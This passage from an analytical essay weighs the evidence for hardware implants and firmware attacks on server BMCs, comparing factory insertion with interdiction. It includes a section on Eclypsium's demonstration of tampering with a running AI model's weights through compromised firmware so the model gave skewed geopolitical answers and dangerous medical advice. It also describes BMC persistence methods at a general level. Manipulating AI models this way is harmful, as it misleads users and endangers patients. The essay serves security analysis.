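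In September, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass authentication and gain higher privileges. These could affect many machines because Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies all use OpenBMC or software derived from it.

Finding such flaws is also getting easier. Moore used AI language models to help analyze 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and in one month the models processed 38 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Most of the leads turned out to be wrong, and checking them took much of the effort. Still, an attacker could do the same work without going near a target, then use one usable flaw against thousands of machines. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a single widely used firmware package and built nine working exploits.

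Attackers already use this route. Moore's history of BMC attacks includes ransomware in 2018 and iLOBleed, malicious firmware that the security firm Amnpardaz reported in 2021 on HPE's iLO 4 controllers. In June 2025 CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, another common BMC firmware package, to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A speaker on *bts 54 cve 2024 54085 the first of its kind*, a podcast from the firmware security company Eclypsium, said that CISA lists a flaw only after verifying reports of real attacks, and that a search of the list found no other BMC flaw.

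An attacker working through software can often get an administrator's account on a BMC easily, but usually needs further flaws to replace its firmware or take over the host. Moore writes of these later stages that "firmware is tough, host more-so".

One of his findings is a way around the firmware problem. On about four generations of one vendor's BMCs, an attacker with a login can restore an unsigned settings archive that places a file where the BMC will run it at every start, and a reset does not remove the file. Hudson's implant exploited much the same weakness, but on the affected machines an attacker could exploit it reliably over the network, without a chip.

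### What an implant still offers

Defenders of the argument can reply that an implant survives when the owner wipes the machine, and that it does not need a software flaw. The first advantage is real but narrower than it sounds, because malware in a BMC's firmware also survives most of what owners do to clean a server:

| Owner's action | Does malicious BMC firmware survive? | Does an implant like Hudson's survive? |
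|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the host's operating system | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the host's disks | Yes | Yes |
| Update the BMC's firmware | Sometimes | Yes, but a changed flash layout may disable it |
| Replace the BMC's flash chip with a clean one | No | Yes |
| Replace the whole board | No | No |

Firmware updates are an unreliable way to remove malicious firmware because the BMC itself installs them and reports the result. iLOBleed faked the installation of upgrades and stayed in place. A hardware implant has a clear advantage over malicious firmware only against an owner who replaces or externally reprograms the flash chips.

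The claim that an implant needs no flaw is partly true. Elkins's implant needed none, but Hudson's and the one in the counterfeit Cisco switch both exploited weaknesses that a better design would remove. However, an implant can use weaknesses that nobody can reach over a network, and an attacker who relies on software may lose access when someone else finds the same flaw. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) reports that runZero found a serious flaw in Lenovo's BMC firmware that turned out to be public already.

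The case for using an implant is strongest when the target's BMCs are on an isolated network. Supermicro's guide advises against exposing a BMC to the internet, according to btw.media, and an owner who follows that advice, keeps BMCs on a separate network and installs updates promptly is protected against much of what Moore found. An attacker who intercepts the server before delivery can install an implant without crossing that network, but still needs a way to get data out afterward, which isolation also makes harder.

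Moore also describes placing hostile hardware on the server's management bus, which neither Hudson nor Elkins did. Network cards, power supplies and graphics processors share this bus with the BMC, which accepts any device on it without authentication. He suggests that an attacker could reach the bus with a counterfeit part, a second-hand expansion card or a network card with compromised firmware. Such a part could look normal and would need no soldering, but none of the real attacks in his history used one.

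These advantages matter most to an attacker who wants one particular, well-defended server and can get physical access to it before its owner does. That describes an intelligence agency much better than a criminal group, which can choose from thousands of exposed machines.

### In the factory or on the way to the buyer

An agency that has decided on an implant must also decide when to insert it. In *Modchips of the State*, Hudson compares the options by what he calls the three Cs of covert operations. The implant should be concealed and contained to a single target, and the attacker should have cover, so that anyone who finds the implant will struggle to work out who put it there.

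| Test | Insertion in the factory | Interdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Yes | Yes |
| Contained | No, because the altered boards may go to any customer | Yes, because the attacker picks the shipment |
| Cover | Poor, especially for a part buried inside the board | Good, because many people handle a shipment |

Hudson is right to prefer interdiction, though it isn't always easier to conceal. A factory inserter has to get past the manufacturer's scans and tests, which an interdictor avoids. But once the boards are in use, the factory's implant can be harder to detect. A buyer who compares ten servers from an order might notice that one has a different part, but not if the factory altered all ten.

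Containment is the bigger difference. Suppose an attacker wants to reach ten servers, and each altered board has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up with someone who discovers and reports the implant. Altering only those ten gives about a 0.1% chance of exposure. If the attacker has to alter a production run of 10,000 boards to reach them, the chance rises to

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. Programming the implants to stay inactive on other customers' servers would prevent suspicious network traffic, but every board would still contain the physical evidence.

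Hudson allows an exception for very custom designs, because a factory that builds a board for one customer knows where the board is going. An implant added at the factory could then be limited to that customer, though perhaps not to a single machine. The exception matters for large cloud companies that order their own boards, but these companies also have the design files and buying power to inspect what they receive, which makes an implant harder to hide.

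Of the two methods, interdiction has the stronger evidence. Leaked NSA documents describe the agency's own interdictions, and the ANT catalog lists devices it could have installed this way. These internal records of an actual program are much better evidence than a demonstration that someone could run one.

The NSA catalog includes malicious firmware as well as added components, so a record of an intercepted shipment does not by itself show which of them the staff installed. Hudson writes that "we know that the NSA has built this sort of design", but the hardware implants he cites from the catalog, GODSURGE and FIREWALK, did not use a BMC's flash line.

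Hostile insertion in a factory remains an allegation based on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The second counterfeit Cisco switch shows that a factory can build a hidden function into a board, but its makers wanted every unit altered, so they did not need to confine the change to selected boards.

### AI servers

Published concern about the BMCs in AI servers is mostly about firmware. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* warns that remote attackers could exploit flaws in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers to install a lasting backdoor and then control the AI models, training data and results. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but NVIDIA's own research supports the general point that BMC flaws are common and serious.

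On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published a more direct demonstration of how an attacker could change a running model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes how the company's researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another scenario, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. The changes took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of them.

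Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium tampered with the firmware and software of the computers that run the models. The easiest target was the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, describes the target as the hardware underpinning major AI models, which could give the impression that Eclypsium had tampered with the hardware itself. None of these accounts mentions an added chip or interposer. The work is therefore evidence about compromised firmware and software, and does not show that anyone has attacked an AI model with an implant.

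Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration, which used an NVIDIA platform. But 何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Two outside hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA. The disagreement is mainly about how often those protections are in place and working, which a single demonstration cannot show.

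An implant could in principle be a first step toward the same result. Eclypsium counts management processors among the parts that control a model's state while it runs, and an implant like Hudson's runs code on one. The attacker would then have to get from the BMC to the host's memory, find the weights and change them in a useful way. Nobody has publicly demonstrated these steps starting from an added component, and the memory protections that NVIDIA mentions could block the attack partway.

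Other work that people cite as an AI hardware threat also involves no implant. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by running a program that disturbed a graphics processor's memory cells and flipped one bit.

### Looking for a confirmed case

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a hostile implant on a BMC or its flash bus. Moore's history of BMC attacks, which runs from 2013 to 2025, contains only software and malicious firmware. The closest cases each lack something:

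| Case | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GODSURGE | A leaked NSA catalog advertised an added component for servers | A recovered device, and any connection to a BMC's flash bus |
| The alleged Supermicro chips | Anonymous sources described them | A chip, a board or a photograph |
| iLOBleed | Malicious firmware ran on real BMCs | An added component |
| The first counterfeit Cisco switch | An added circuit altered data from a memory chip | A BMC, and any sign of spying |

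The lack of a confirmed case is evidence against such attacks, but its strength depends on how often someone would find an implant and make it public. Suppose each implant had a 1% chance of leading to a published and verified discovery. If attackers had planted 500, the chance of no such discovery would be less than 1%. With ten, it would be about 90%. The lack of a confirmed case would then be strong evidence against a large campaign, but very weak evidence against attacks on a few carefully chosen targets.

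The 1% is a guess, and the true rate could be much lower. Few owners X-ray their boards, and a government that found an implant might keep it secret to protect its investigation. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance that 500 implants would all go unreported would be about 61%.
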